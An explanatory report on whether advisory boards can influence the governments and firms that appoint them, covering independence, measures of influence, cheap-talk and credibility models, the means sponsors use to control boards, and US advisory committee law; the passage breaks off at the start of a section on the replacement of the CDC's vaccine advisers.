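# Whether advisory boards can influence the governments and firms that appoint them

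## What an advisory board is and what counts as influence

In the mid-1990s the Defense Trade Advisory Group, a panel drawn mostly from the arms industry, advised the US State Department that the government should lift a ban on selling advanced weapons to Latin America. The government lifted the restrictions in 1997, but only after the industry had also lobbied hard outside the panel. The Center for Public Integrity, the investigative newsroom that reported the episode, found it hard to tell how much influence the panel had.

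An advisory board is a standing or temporary body that advises a sponsor, which need not follow the advice. The sponsor is the government, ruler or firm that creates the board and can change or close it. Boards may also be called councils, committees, commissions, panels or task forces. In about 2008, the Center for Public Integrity put the number attached to the executive branch of the US government at more than 900, with about 67,000 members.

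Several other bodies look similar but have powers that an advisory board lacks. A company's board of directors sets strategy, oversees risk and can replace senior executives. A regulator writes rules, monitors firms and penalises those that break them. An auditor checks accounts or procedures against a standard, whereas an advisory board advises the sponsor on what to do. A legislature passes laws and approves spending, so a government that loses a vote there cannot simply go ahead with what was rejected.

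A body's name is a poor guide to whether it is advisory. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses "ethics board" for any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. Its examples include Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram are binding, and a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leaders on AI. Only the Microsoft committee is an advisory board in the sense used here.

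A sponsor overrides its board when it acts against the board's advice. New Zealand's prime minister Jacinda Ardern did so openly when she ruled out a capital gains tax, one of the main recommendations of her government's Tax Working Group (Sustainable Governance Indicators, *Does the government regularly take into account advice from non-governmental experts*). Some rules discourage overrides but don't make the advice binding. Under a duty to respond, the sponsor must answer advice publicly, usually by following it or explaining why not. A legal trigger is a rule outside the board that attaches consequences to its advice, such as insurance coverage or a formal investigation.

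### Independence on paper and in practice

A board is nominally independent if it is called independent in its title or charter, whatever happens in practice. It is de facto independent if its members can reach and state conclusions the sponsor dislikes without losing their seats, their access to information or their audience.

A board's independence in law can differ greatly from its independence in practice. Under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, committees should not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority", but Congress included no penalties for violations. Richard Jackson, a former director at the Centers for Disease Control, told the Center for Public Integrity that in 2001 administration staff had called committee members to ask whom they had voted for.

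Judging a particular board requires looking at both the written rules and actual conduct. The questions below adapt for advisory boards the kind of checklist that *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) sets out for regulators.

| Question | Rule to look for in the charter | Fact to look for in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Several nominating bodies and published criteria | Party, business or personal ties between members and sponsor |
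| Who pays? | A fixed budget that does not depend on the advice | Other income that members draw from the sponsor |
| Who informs? | A right to see documents and question staff | Whether members heard of a plan before the decision or after it |
| Who publishes? | A right to publish without the sponsor's consent | Reports that the sponsor delayed, edited or kept secret |
| Who renews? | Long single terms, or renewal by someone other than the sponsor | Which members lost their seats at the end of a term |
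| Who dismisses? | Dismissal only for stated causes | Removals or closures that followed unwelcome advice |

Researchers disagree about how far good rules produce good conduct, and most of the measurement concerns regulators. Gilardi and Maggetti compared the formal and de facto independence of 16 European regulators and found only a weak, statistically insignificant link, with formal rules accounting for about 5% of the variation in practice. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than its rules suggested, and the Dutch telecoms regulator was less so. They concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

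Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, found a more hopeful result among regulators in seven sectors and 17 Western European countries. They used the turnover of agency heads as a stand-in for political control, including how often a head left within six months of a change of government. By that measure, formal independence was an important determinant of actual independence, as were the rule of law and the number of political actors whose consent a government needs to act.

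These findings conflict less than they seem to. Sixteen cases are too few to exclude a sizeable effect, and a rule can help without being necessary or sufficient. Turnover is also an imperfect measure, since an agency head may keep the job by never displeasing anyone. Hanretty and Koop do not consider an agency fully independent if it takes politicians' preferences into account in its decisions, even if no politician interferes. An adviser who softens a report in the hope of reappointment is not fully independent either. Written rules probably protect advisers less than they protect regulators, because regulators are usually established by statute, while many boards operate under a charter that the sponsor wrote and can rewrite.

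Membership lists also need careful reading. *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*, a draft paper by Forum and Hesstvedt (2025), matches more than 15,000 members of Norwegian commissions against lists of election candidates from 1972 to 2023, and argues that the commissions are more partisan than scholars had thought. That is a reason to doubt the label "non-partisan", but it doesn't show how members behaved on the commissions. A former candidate may belong to an opposition party or disagree with her own.

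### Influence and the agreement rate

A board can be independent and have no effect, as the New Zealand tax case suggests, so influence needs a separate definition. In *Expert knowledge and policymaking*, Christensen (2020) borrows one from research on interest groups, defining influence as "an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with her preferences". This report uses a slightly wider definition, in which influence is any difference between what the sponsor did and what it would have done without the board. This includes effects that no member wanted. For example, if a government passes an unpopular measure only because it can point to a panel of professors, the panel has influenced the decision, even if every professor on it opposed the measure.

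The agreement rate, the share of a board's recommendations that match the sponsor's later decisions, is the easiest figure for sponsors to quote, but it does not measure influence. Suppose a board makes 100 recommendations and the sponsor follows 90, but would have taken 85 of those steps anyway because they were already planned or its own officials wanted them. If rejected recommendations have no effect, the agreement rate is 90%, but the board changed only 5 decisions. Under the same assumption, a board whose sponsor follows 30 of 100 recommendations, 10 of them already planned, has an agreement rate of 30% but changed 20 decisions, four times as many.

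A high agreement rate can even be a sign that a board is weak. The rate rises when sponsors choose members who already share their views, or when members recommend only what they expect the sponsor to accept. Christensen also warns that a match between experts' preferences and a decision may reflect the influence of other actors who wanted the same thing, which is the difficulty with the Latin American arms ban. An agreement rate also gives every decision equal weight, so abandoning a weapons programme counts no more than rewording a form.

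The opposite error is to miss influence that leaves no trace. A sponsor that expects its board to refuse a plan may drop the plan before anyone submits it. If the sponsor in the first example had shelved three projects for this reason, the board would have changed eight decisions, but three of them would not appear in the minutes. Anyone can claim that a board's existence deterred something, though. The claim is credible only if drafts, internal messages or testimony show that a plan existed and that the expected objection stopped it. Even when an objection is recorded, the cause can be unclear. In March 2026, OpenAI postponed an erotic mode for ChatGPT that its well-being council had unanimously opposed, but the company said it was giving priority to other products, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*.

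Nobody can observe what a sponsor would have done without its board, so researchers approximate it, and Christensen describes three methods:

- **Process-tracing** follows a decision step by step: what the experts wanted at the start, what access they had, how they pressed their case, how decision-makers responded and how far the outcome matches. Christensen has studied economists' part in tax reform this way, with interviews and documents.
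- **Attributed influence** relies on asking participants and observers how much a group mattered. It collects perceptions, and usually only a few people have first-hand knowledge of any one decision.
- **Preference attainment** compares recommendations with outcomes across many cases. It is the agreement rate under another name and inherits its faults, though a duty to respond makes the comparison easier, because the government then has to state its decision on each report.

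Process-tracing comes closest to showing what a government or firm would have done without the advice, especially when a dated plan from before the advice survives. But it is slow, and a researcher can apply it to only a handful of cases at a time. Most general claims about how much influence boards have therefore rest on one of the two weaker methods.

### What sponsors do with advice

Carol Weiss, who spent years studying what American officials did with social research, thought that expert advice rarely works in the most obvious way, by supplying information missing from a pending decision. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, research can settle a decision only if someone has a well-defined decision to make, the issue turns at least partly on information, and clear findings arrive in time without running against strong political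 interests. She called the expectation that research would be used this way "wildly optimistic" and thought that direct effects, where they occurred, usually concerned low-level, narrow decisions. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) adds an exception, the census, whose results nobody has to be persuaded to act on because a law translates them almost by formula into the number of congressional seats each state receives.

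Weiss believed that research more often works through what she called enlightenment. Concepts and general findings spread over years among officials and the informed public, and change which problems they notice and which options they consider. Wrong and oversimplified ideas spread the same way, and she wrote that the process may come to resemble "endarkenment". A board's influence through enlightenment is hard to measure because the effect arrives late, isn't tied to any single decision and mixes with everything else that officials have read and heard.

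Christina Boswell, a political scientist who studied immigration policy, asked why governments keep commissioning research that they regularly disregard. Electoral pressure, overworked officials and badly written reports may each explain the neglect, but none of them explains the continued demand. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, Boswell answers that expert knowledge also has symbolic uses. In its legitimising use, an organisation gains credibility by being seen to consult experts. In its substantiating use, a party to a dispute cites expert knowledge to support the policy it already prefers and to undermine its rivals. She groups Weiss's enlightenment with problem-solving, since both assume that officials value research for its effect on policy. In *The return of the expert*, written during the coronavirus pandemic, Boswell (2020) also described expert advice as an "insurance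 policy" that would let the government blame the scientists if things went wrong.

These categories are easier to define than to apply. The National Research Council notes that the boundaries blur and that officials probably cannot say which use they are making of a given report. Christensen's more damaging criticism is that the scheme conflates why a sponsor sought advice with what the advice did. An expert appointed for symbolic reasons "may in the end have considerable policy influence", so the motive for appointing a board is weak evidence of the board's effects.

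### Decoration, design or escape

Some people think advisory boards are merely decorative. They argue that the sponsor picks the members, controls what they see and decides what happens next, so a board can make a choice look respectable but cannot change it. Critics of AI firms speak of "ethics washing" when ethical principles serve mainly as public relations, and they can make the same charge against a board. A harsher version of this view sees boards as a form of co-optation, the practice of bringing potential opponents into an organisation's advisory or governing structure to reduce the threat they pose. Boswell's symbolic uses support the view that boards are decorative. But sponsors sometimes close boards, which they would not need to do if the boards were purely decorative. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, accused the George W. Bush administration of abolishing panels "they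 think may be too honest". Still, a closure shows at most that a board had become a nuisance, not that it had changed a decision.

Others think that well-designed boards work. Schuett and colleagues break the design of an AI ethics board into its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources, and ask how each choice affects the board's ability to reduce risk. They acknowledge that design has limits, since a board that advises a company's directors will find its work harder if the directors care mainly about profit or prestige. The sponsor also usually chooses the design, and a sponsor that wants no interference can choose a weak one. But governments sometimes limit their own control over the bodies they create. Gilardi and Maggetti report that European governments gave utility regulators more formal independence than regulators of food or the environment, and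 explain this by the need to assure private investors that politicians would not manipulate the market. Whether sponsors of advisory boards face comparable pressure depends on outsiders, such as investors, courts and voters, as much as on the boards' charters.

A third opinion is that a board can escape its sponsor's control, which here means producing an outcome that the sponsor did not want and could not prevent without unacceptable losses. This argument builds on the symbolic uses of advice. A board can lend authority only if the public believes that its members have some of their own, and members who have it can use it against the sponsor or withdraw it. One of the cases usually cited is South Africa's Natives Representative Council, a purely advisory body that turned against the government that had created it. Such cases are memorable, while boards that change nothing leave historians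 little to write about. A list of escapes can therefore show that escape is possible, but it is almost no evidence of how often it happens.

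## Why a sponsor appoints a board it need not obey

A sponsor that appoints a board risks having the members object in public to something it plans to do. It could avoid this risk by consulting only its own staff. Sponsors appoint boards anyway for at least five reasons: information, credibility, delay, shared blame and co-optation.

Some sponsors appoint a board because its members have knowledge that the sponsor lacks. They need candid advice before they decide, and they do not need to publish it. Other sponsors want credibility. They may already know what they intend to do, but need a parliament, customers or investors to believe that the plan is sound. Outsiders then have to hear the advice, and the members need reputations that do not depend on the sponsor.

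Delay requires less of the members. While a commission sits, the sponsor has a respectable reason not to decide, and by the time the commission reports, an election may have passed or public anger may have faded. A board can also share the blame for a decision, which is the "insurance policy" that Boswell described, but only if the sponsor does what the board recommended. A sponsor that acts against written advice is easier to blame, because there is a record that somebody warned it. Co-optation, which the sociologist Philip Selznick studied at the Tennessee Valley Authority, gives opponents seats on the board, so they have something to lose by attacking the sponsor, but it also gives them information and a platform.

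Sponsors often have several motives for appointing a board. A company that sets up a council on well-being, as OpenAI did, may want both psychologists' knowledge and the public's confidence. These motives can conflict, because the adviser who best informs a sponsor may be a poor choice for persuading anyone else. Economists and political scientists have studied this conflict in formal models, mostly of information and credibility. The people in these models calculate well and understand each other's interests, so the results show what a board could do for a sponsor, not how often boards do it.

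### Advice as information

Advice loses detail as the interests of adviser and sponsor diverge. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker does not and sends her a message, after which she takes an action that affects them both. The message is what economists call cheap talk, meaning that the adviser faces no direct penalty for sending it and the decision-maker cannot check it.

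A simple case shows why advice loses detail. Suppose a ministry must set the budget for a flood barrier. The right figure for the ministry is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the adviser knows it. The adviser always wants the ministry to spend 10 more than that. If the ministry believed exact figures, the adviser would gain by adding 10. A ministry that expected this would subtract 10, so exact figures cannot be credible.

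The adviser can still credibly say "low" for figures below 30 and "high" for figures above it. The ministry responds by choosing the middle of the range it is told, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If the true figure is exactly 30, the adviser wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, and so has no preference between the two words. Below 30 the adviser prefers the result of saying "low", and above 30 the result of saying "high", so lying never helps. If the adviser wanted only 5 more than the ministry, the adviser could credibly distinguish three ranges, and with a difference of only 1, seven ranges. If the adviser wanted 25 more, the ministry could learn nothing from what the adviser said.

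Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser in their model always, in effect, reports only the interval in which the truth lies. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof and supplies a correct version, but the theorem stands. Advisory board members who know a great deal but want something different from the sponsor may therefore have no credible way to be precise, so a vague report is not necessarily a sign of ignorance or timidity.

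The result also depends on how well the sponsor understands its options. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) studied decisions with many possible actions and much uncertainty. They found an equilibrium, a stable pattern of behaviour, in which the outcome is exactly what the adviser would choose with full authority. The ministry in the flood example can correct for a known bias by spending less, but a sponsor choosing among many untried measures may not know which way to correct. Advisers may therefore have the most influence when the sponsor understands its options least, though the model may have other equilibria in which they have less.

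If shared interests make advice more precise, a sponsor has some reason to appoint people who agree with it. Calvert (1985) argued in *The value of biased information* that a sponsor may also want a friendly adviser because her objection can be especially informative. Suppose a minister favours a project, thinks it 40% likely to fail, and will cancel it only if that chance rises above 80%. A neutral but fallible adviser objects to 70% of the projects that would fail and 30% of those that would succeed. Her objection raises the chance of failure to about 61%, so the minister goes ahead whatever she says. An adviser who shares the minister's enthusiasm objects to 30% of the projects that would fail and only 2% of those that would succeed. She objects only 13% of the time, but her objection raises the chance of failure to about 91%, so the minister cancels.

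Calvert concluded that in some circumstances a rational decision-maker should seek out sources that share her leaning, though the habit looks like a failing. His argument does not depend on biased advice being cheaper or more pleasant to hear. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to three foreign-policy decisions and thought warnings from like-minded sources especially important to leaders who must answer for their mistakes. These illustrative cases show that the argument can fit real decisions, but not how often it does.

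A board full of the sponsor's friends is therefore weak evidence that the sponsor wants no information. But friends can inform the sponsor only if they are willing to object and know enough to recognise a bad plan. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) examines a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. If the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser instead. A sponsor that replaces an expert with a loyalist may therefore be responding sensibly to advice it no longer trusts, but an outsider cannot easily distinguish this from punishing the expert for bad news.

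### Advice as persuasion

Approval from a friendly adviser does little to convince anyone else. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) describes this problem for a well-meaning president or minister. An executive with bad motives can make the same statements and give equally plausible reasons, so voters who cannot tell the two apart may deny both of them powers they would gladly give the well-meaning one. A statement helps voters tell them apart only if an executive with bad motives would find it hard to copy or would lose by copying it.

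Hiring an expert to vouch for the plan is one solution, but it fails if the sponsor controls the expert. The economist Rasmusen points out that if the sponsor picks a biased expert or bribes a neutral one, the audience will ignore the expert just as it ignored the sponsor. The sponsor has then paid for the expert and the bribe and gained nothing, so it would be better off if it were unable to bribe anyone.

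*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) extends Calvert's work to a policy-maker who wants to learn about a project and must also win a vote on it. In the model, a person's view of the project is the sum of a known leaning and an uncertain benefit that only the adviser can observe. Suppose the uncertain benefit can lie anywhere between −10 and +10 and the policy-maker's leaning is +4. She then wants to proceed whenever the benefit is above −4. To learn, she should choose an adviser whose leaning is also +4, because that adviser will say "yes" in exactly those cases.

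That "yes" implies an average uncertain benefit of 3, which would convince a parliament whose leaning is −2, but not one whose leaning is −4. An adviser whose leaning is +2 could persuade the more sceptical parliament, because that adviser's "yes" implies an average uncertain benefit of 4, which is just enough. The policy-maker would then lose the projects whose uncertain benefit lies between −4 and −2. These make up a tenth of all projects and are the ones she values least among those she wants. With these illustrative figures, the more sceptical adviser gives her an average gain of 4.8 per project, compared with zero if parliament rejects everything and 4.9 if she needed no vote at all. A sponsor that needs someone else's consent can therefore lose little by appointing an adviser with some independence.

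An audience such as a parliament can exploit this by seeming more hostile than it is. The policy-maker then has a reason to choose a more sceptical adviser, from whom parliament learns more. But if parliament seems unpredictable, the policy-maker is unsure what would convince it, so she gains less from trying and chooses an adviser whose views are closer to her own.

### A worked example on credibility

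In this illustrative example, the public thinks a sponsor's plan is 60% likely to be safe, and the sponsor can send it to one of two boards. The captive board endorses every safe plan and 95% of unsafe ones. The more independent board endorses 90% of safe plans and 20% of unsafe ones. The public knows these rates. The table shows what happens to 100 such plans, of which 60 are safe and 40 unsafe.

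| | Captive board | More independent board |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plans endorsed | 60 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Unsafe plans endorsed | 38 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Plans refused | 2 | 38 |
| Chance that an endorsed plan is safe | 60 ÷ 98, about 61% | 54 ÷ 62, about 87% |
| Chance that a refused plan is safe | 0 ÷ 2, or 0% | 6 ÷ 38, about 16% |

The captive board's endorsement raises the public's belief that a plan is safe from 60% to only about 61%, because the board would probably have endorsed an unsafe plan too. The independent board's endorsement raises it to about 87%. In exchange, the sponsor must accept that the independent board refuses to endorse 38 of every 100 plans, including six safe ones.

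Appointing an independent board helps the sponsor only if the public is moderately sceptical. Suppose people will accept a plan once they are 75% sure that it is safe. They will then accept no plans if there is no board or a captive one, but 62 out of 100 if the board is independent. If 60% is enough, they would have accepted every plan anyway, and the independent board can only hurt the sponsor. If they insist on 90%, neither board can help.

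Unlike an approval, a refusal is stronger evidence when it comes from the captive board. That board refuses only two plans in 100, but it never refuses a safe one, so any plan it refuses must be unsafe. This is an extreme case of Calvert's friendly adviser. When the independent board refuses a plan, there is still about a 16% chance that the plan is safe, so the sponsor can dispute the refusal. However, the captive board's refusals give little protection, because it approves 38 of the 40 unsafe plans.

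### Advice heard by two audiences

The boards in the example behave the same way whoever is listening, but real advisers may not. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes when a speaker is more honest in public than in private. For an advisory board, the two audiences can be the sponsor and the public. Let *v* be what the board gains when the sponsor believes the truth instead of the opposite, and let *w* be what it gains when the public does. Each has one value if the plan is safe and another if it is unsafe. A negative value means the board would rather deceive that audience.

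In private, an audience can believe the board only if neither value for that audience is negative. In public, the board makes a single statement to both audiences, so they can believe it only if *v* + *w* is not negative in either state. Farrell and Gibbons distinguished five cases, which the table illustrates with invented values.

| Case | *v* (safe, unsafe) | *w* (safe, unsafe) | Sum | Where honest advice is possible |
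|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | In private with either audience, and in public |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | In private with the sponsor, and in public |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | Only in public |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, −3 | −2, −2 | Only in private with the sponsor |
| No communication | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −2, −2 | Nowhere |

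Mutual discipline is the least obvious case. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants bond-raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. Neither would believe what the firm said in private. If the firm has to make one statement to both, its incentives to overstate and understate profits can cancel out, which makes the statement credible. Letters of recommendation are an example of subversion, because a writer who knows that the candidate will read the letter may be less honest with the employer.

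Publishing a board's advice can make it better or worse. If members would be frank with a minister but are afraid of alarming the public, opening every meeting to the public may leave the minister with bland advice. But if members are tempted to tell the sponsor and its critics separately what each wants to hear, a single public report may be the only statement either side should believe.

A sponsor may also prefer to reveal nothing. Farrell and Gibbons mention a government that plans to build a highway through one of two neighbourhoods and wants residents of both to keep investing in their homes. They may do so as long as neither group knows the route, so the government gains by staying silent. A commission that is still deliberating can serve the same purpose, so a sponsor can have a rational reason to delay even when it has already decided.

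Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a second audience matters. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had participants play such games in a laboratory. Senders conveyed more information in games where theory allows honest communication than in games where it allows only meaningless talk, and adding an audience changed what they communicated. The participants played briefly under fixed rules, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how members of real boards behave.

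### A council able to act against the ruler

A sponsor can go further and give a council the power to punish it. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explained why even an autocrat may gain from this. A would-be ruler needs captains to fight for him, but he can reward them only after he has won, when he needs them less and is tempted to withhold the reward. Captains who foresee this will not fight, so the ruler does better if they can punish him for breaking his word.

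Myerson compared three kinds of ruler. An absolute ruler deals with each captain separately, so if he cheats one, that captain can desert him, but the others do not find out. A ruler with a weak court lets his captains meet and exchange complaints. If he cheats one, none of them will fight for him when the next challenger arrives. A ruler with a strong court faces a challenge as soon as his captains lose confidence in him, and he falls.

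In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler's revenue is 90 per period, a challenger arrives every five periods on average, and each rival has 30 captains. To match a rival, the ruler must pay 30 captains 2.5 each, which takes 75 of his 90. When later income counts for less than present income, honoring this bargain is worth 100 to him, while paying nobody and keeping all the revenue until the next challenger arrives is worth 360. A ruler with a weak court would therefore cheat, and the captains know this, so none join him. With a strong court, cheating is worth nothing, so the captains can trust his promise. An absolute ruler cannot raise any force against rivals with more than about 12 captains, and the limit rises to about 16 with a weak court and about 38 with a strong one.

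The comparison with advisory boards is imperfect because Myerson's captains control something the ruler cannot do without. Most boards resemble the weak court at best. Their members can withdraw support, but this hurts the sponsor only later, at the next election or scandal, when it may already have what it wanted. On Myerson's model, a sponsor should be most willing to accept real checks before it has won the money, votes or trust it needs, and members should gain strength from meeting as a group. Myerson notes that even one courtier's unexplained absence can alert the others to a problem, a warning they would not get if the ruler consulted them one by one.

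Some rulers, including Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, have terrorised their own courts and survived. Myerson calls them exceptional cases in which early supporters misjudged the leader. That may be true, but it makes his theory harder to test, since any tyrant's survival can be explained this way. In *Accessing the State*, Meng argues that institutions bind an autocrat only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and limits the leader's discretion over power and resources. A council that can only talk gives its members little such access.

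### When the sponsor goes ahead anyway

A board without power over the sponsor can still make an override expensive. Let *b* be what the plan is worth to the sponsor, *p* the chance that the board's dissent becomes public, and *c* the cost to the sponsor if it does. The sponsor goes ahead against the advice if

*b* > *p* × *c*.

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 40, the threshold is *p* = 0.25. If the dissent has a 10% chance of becoming public, the expected loss is 4 and the sponsor proceeds. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 20 and the sponsor drops the plan. These numbers are also illustrative.

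A board can thus change the decision by convincing the sponsor that the plan is worse than it thought, which lowers *b*, or by making an override more likely to become known or more damaging, which raises *p* or *c*. The second way works even if the sponsor's opinion of the plan hasn't changed. A right for the board to publish or a duty for the sponsor to respond raises *p*. If dissent is certain to become public, the sponsor in the example proceeds only if *c* is below 10.

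The cost *c* probably depends on which board dissents. When the captive board refuses a plan, the public learns that the plan is unsafe, and the sponsor cannot claim that the board was always hostile. The independent board refuses so often that overriding it may look like an ordinary disagreement, so *c* may be lower for each of its refusals, although there are 19 times as many of them.

A sponsor that wants credibility cannot reduce *p* to zero. If people know that a plan went to the board and hear nothing more, they can guess what the board said. Secrecy protects an override best when outsiders do not know that the sponsor asked for advice.

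### What the example omits

The example treats each plan as the last, but an exposed override may lead the public to discount the board's later endorsements. If the public requires 75% confidence and each accepted plan is worth 10, submitting a plan to the independent board is worth 6.2 on average, because the board endorses 62% of plans. If one exposed override made the board's endorsement worthless for the next ten plans, the sponsor would lose another 62. Its total loss would rise from 40 to 102, and the threshold for *p* would fall from 0.25 to about 0.10. A sponsor that expects to need its board again should therefore override it less often than one that is about to leave office.

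The example also assumes that members endorse plans at fixed rates, although members who want reappointment may change them. Suppose that members of the independent board, hoping to keep their seats, endorse half of the 32 unsafe plans they would otherwise refuse. An endorsed plan would then be only about 69% likely to be safe (54 ÷ 78), below the 75% that the public insists on. Concern for a professional reputation can also distort advice, because an adviser who wants to seem competent may move a forecast towards what everyone expects, for fear that an extreme one will look like a mistake. Farrell and Gibbons leave reputation out, and Letterie and Swank expect their own results to hold over time only if the adviser cares little about the future.

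Finally, the public in the example knows how each board behaves and notices what it does. People who mistake the captive board for the independent one will think an endorsed plan is 87% likely to be safe when the correct figure is 61%. The sponsor then gets the credibility of independence without any refusals, which is the main attraction of a board that is independent only on paper. Inattention also makes overriding a board less damaging to the sponsor. If the board publishes every dissent but the public notices only one in five, the effective value of *p* is 0.2, and the sponsor in the example goes ahead.

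## How sponsors control the boards they appoint

Overriding a board's published advice can harm a sponsor, so the sponsor has reason to influence the advice before the board gives it. Most ways of doing this are legal and look like ordinary administration. A board needs a charter, members and a meeting schedule, and the sponsor usually decides all three.

### The means of control

Sponsors first control a board through the mandate they give it. A board told to advise on how to carry out a plan is not asked whether the plan is a mistake. Since 1992, the Defense Trade Advisory Group has had the task of helping the State Department reduce "impediments to legitimate exports" while safeguarding national security. That task presupposes that some export controls are impediments.

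Sponsors probably exert the most control by choosing a board's members, since people who already agree with the sponsor need no pressure later. Sponsors can also easily defend their choices by pointing to each member's qualifications. In 1968 and 1969, officials at the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare kept prominent scientists off its panels, ostensibly because they had failed security checks. *Science* magazine found several cases where the reasons seemed political, and the department agreed to stop blacklisting nominees, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

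Sponsors can influence members after appointment through their terms and pay. A member on a short renewable term risks losing the seat with each unwelcome vote, and may want to keep it even if it is unpaid. David Vladeck, a law professor who had brought at least ten lawsuits over federal panels, said in the Center for Public Integrity's *Network of 900 advisory panels wields unseen power* (2007) that some appointments had become "political payback". He also described how officials can take the agenda away from a full committee by having a working group decide a matter in private. The committee then adopts the decision at a public meeting that is only a formality.

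Members also depend on the sponsor's staff for much of their information, so the sponsor can shape their advice as effectively by withholding a study as by excluding a critic. If the sponsor asks for advice after it has signed contracts or announced a date, members can approve or object, but they have no time to redesign the plan. The sponsor can also avoid advice altogether by not calling meetings. The US National Vaccine Advisory Committee had last met in 2024 when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., sought new members for it in August 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026).

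Secrecy makes dissent less likely to become public. In 1993, the White House resisted requests for the records of Hillary Clinton's health-care task force and released them only after the group had disbanded. A sponsor can also turn to a rival adviser. In 1996, Congress let the Federal Aviation Administration create small panels of agency and industry officials. By 2008, these private panels had largely replaced an older committee that met in public and included passengers' groups.

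A sponsor can remove a critic without explanation by not renewing the critic's term. Closing the whole board attracts more attention, but the motive may still be unclear. In 1993, President Clinton ordered agencies to close at least a third of their committees, so a closure under that order is weak evidence that the agency disliked the committee's advice. In 2007, the Environmental Protection Agency disbanded a committee on pollution and toxic substances. The committee had been dormant since three environmental scientists resigned in protest at the conduct of industry members, so closing it removed little active advice.

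| Means | Cost to the sponsor | How an outsider could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Nobody looks for flaws outside the question | Compare the charter with the main decisions in the field |
| Choice of members | Approval convinces fewer people, and shared mistakes go unnoticed | Compare members' past statements and income with those of rejected candidates |
| Terms and pay | Warnings become milder, and experience leaves with short-serving members | Compare each member's votes with later reappointments |
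| Agenda | Experts spend their time on minor questions | List the sponsor's major decisions that never reached a meeting |
| Information | Advice fails when the missing evidence comes out | Look in the minutes for requests that staff refused |
| Timing | The sponsor hears of problems too late to fix them cheaply | Compare the date of the request with dated drafts and contracts |
| Secrecy | The public gives little weight to advice it cannot read | Count the meetings that produced no published report |
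| Rival adviser | The two bodies may contradict each other in public | Look for a newer body with an overlapping mandate and friendlier members |
| Non-renewal | Expertise goes, and former members may speak freely | Check whether dissenters leave more often than others |
| Closure | The sponsor can no longer cite the board's approval | Check what the board last advised and whether similar boards survived |

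Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so several together are better evidence than any one alone. The earlier methods are generally easier for the sponsor to use and harder to detect. Outsiders can read a closed board's last report, but a narrow mandate may leave no trace of the advice that members would otherwise have given.

### What US law requires and what it leaves to the sponsor

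By the end of the 1960s, at least 1,800 committees were advising US federal agencies, mostly out of public view. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to reduce their number and make them accountable. Under the Act, a committee's membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and the functions it performs. Meetings and records must generally be public, with exceptions for matters such as national security. Agencies should create a committee only when it is essential and close it when its work is finished.

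The sponsor can still choose the members, decide what to ask and ignore the answer. Enforcement is also weak. The General Services Administration, which oversees the system, can offer guidance but cannot compel an agency to comply, so anyone who wants records or a panel with different members must sue. Such cases can take years, and some have narrowed the law. In 1983, an appeals court exempted subcommittees that deal only with technical subjects and make no policy recommendations, which gave agencies a reason to move work into them. The same court exempted a panel that a contractor had assembled for an agency.

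Industry can dominate panels despite the balance rule. Usually only one or two of the Defense Trade Advisory Group's 40 to 50 members were scholars or think-tank analysts, and in 2006 none were. Boeing kept its representative on the panel even after paying $15 million that year to settle charges that it had broken arms-export law, the subject on which the panel gave advice. Members argued that only industry people understood the details of the rules. That expertise is a good reason to appoint some of them, but not a reason to do without outside critics.

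In education, an inspector general reviewed the résumés of 25 people on panels advising on federal reading grants and found that six had significant professional connections to a teaching method that required a particular reading programme. These examples date from before 2008, and journalists selected them because they looked bad, so they do not show how common the problem was. But a 2004 study by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that many agencies did not systematically collect information on candidates' points of view. Without that information, an agency can hardly know whether its panel is balanced.

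Lawsuits occasionally change who sits on a board. Earthjustice, an environmental law firm, sued and forced the US trade representative to appoint an environmental representative to a chemicals panel. But one seat may not change many votes, and in 1989 a federal appeals judge thought the rule requiring balanced boards was almost impossible to enforce. In 2025, vaccine advisers became the subject of a much larger test.

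### The replacement of the vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Several laws give its advice unusual force. Once the CDC director adopts a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient. Congress has also tied Medicaid and veterans' benefits to ACIP's recommendations. Under the Vaccines for Children programme, the committee votes on which vaccines the government buys for children who qualify, including those from low-income families.

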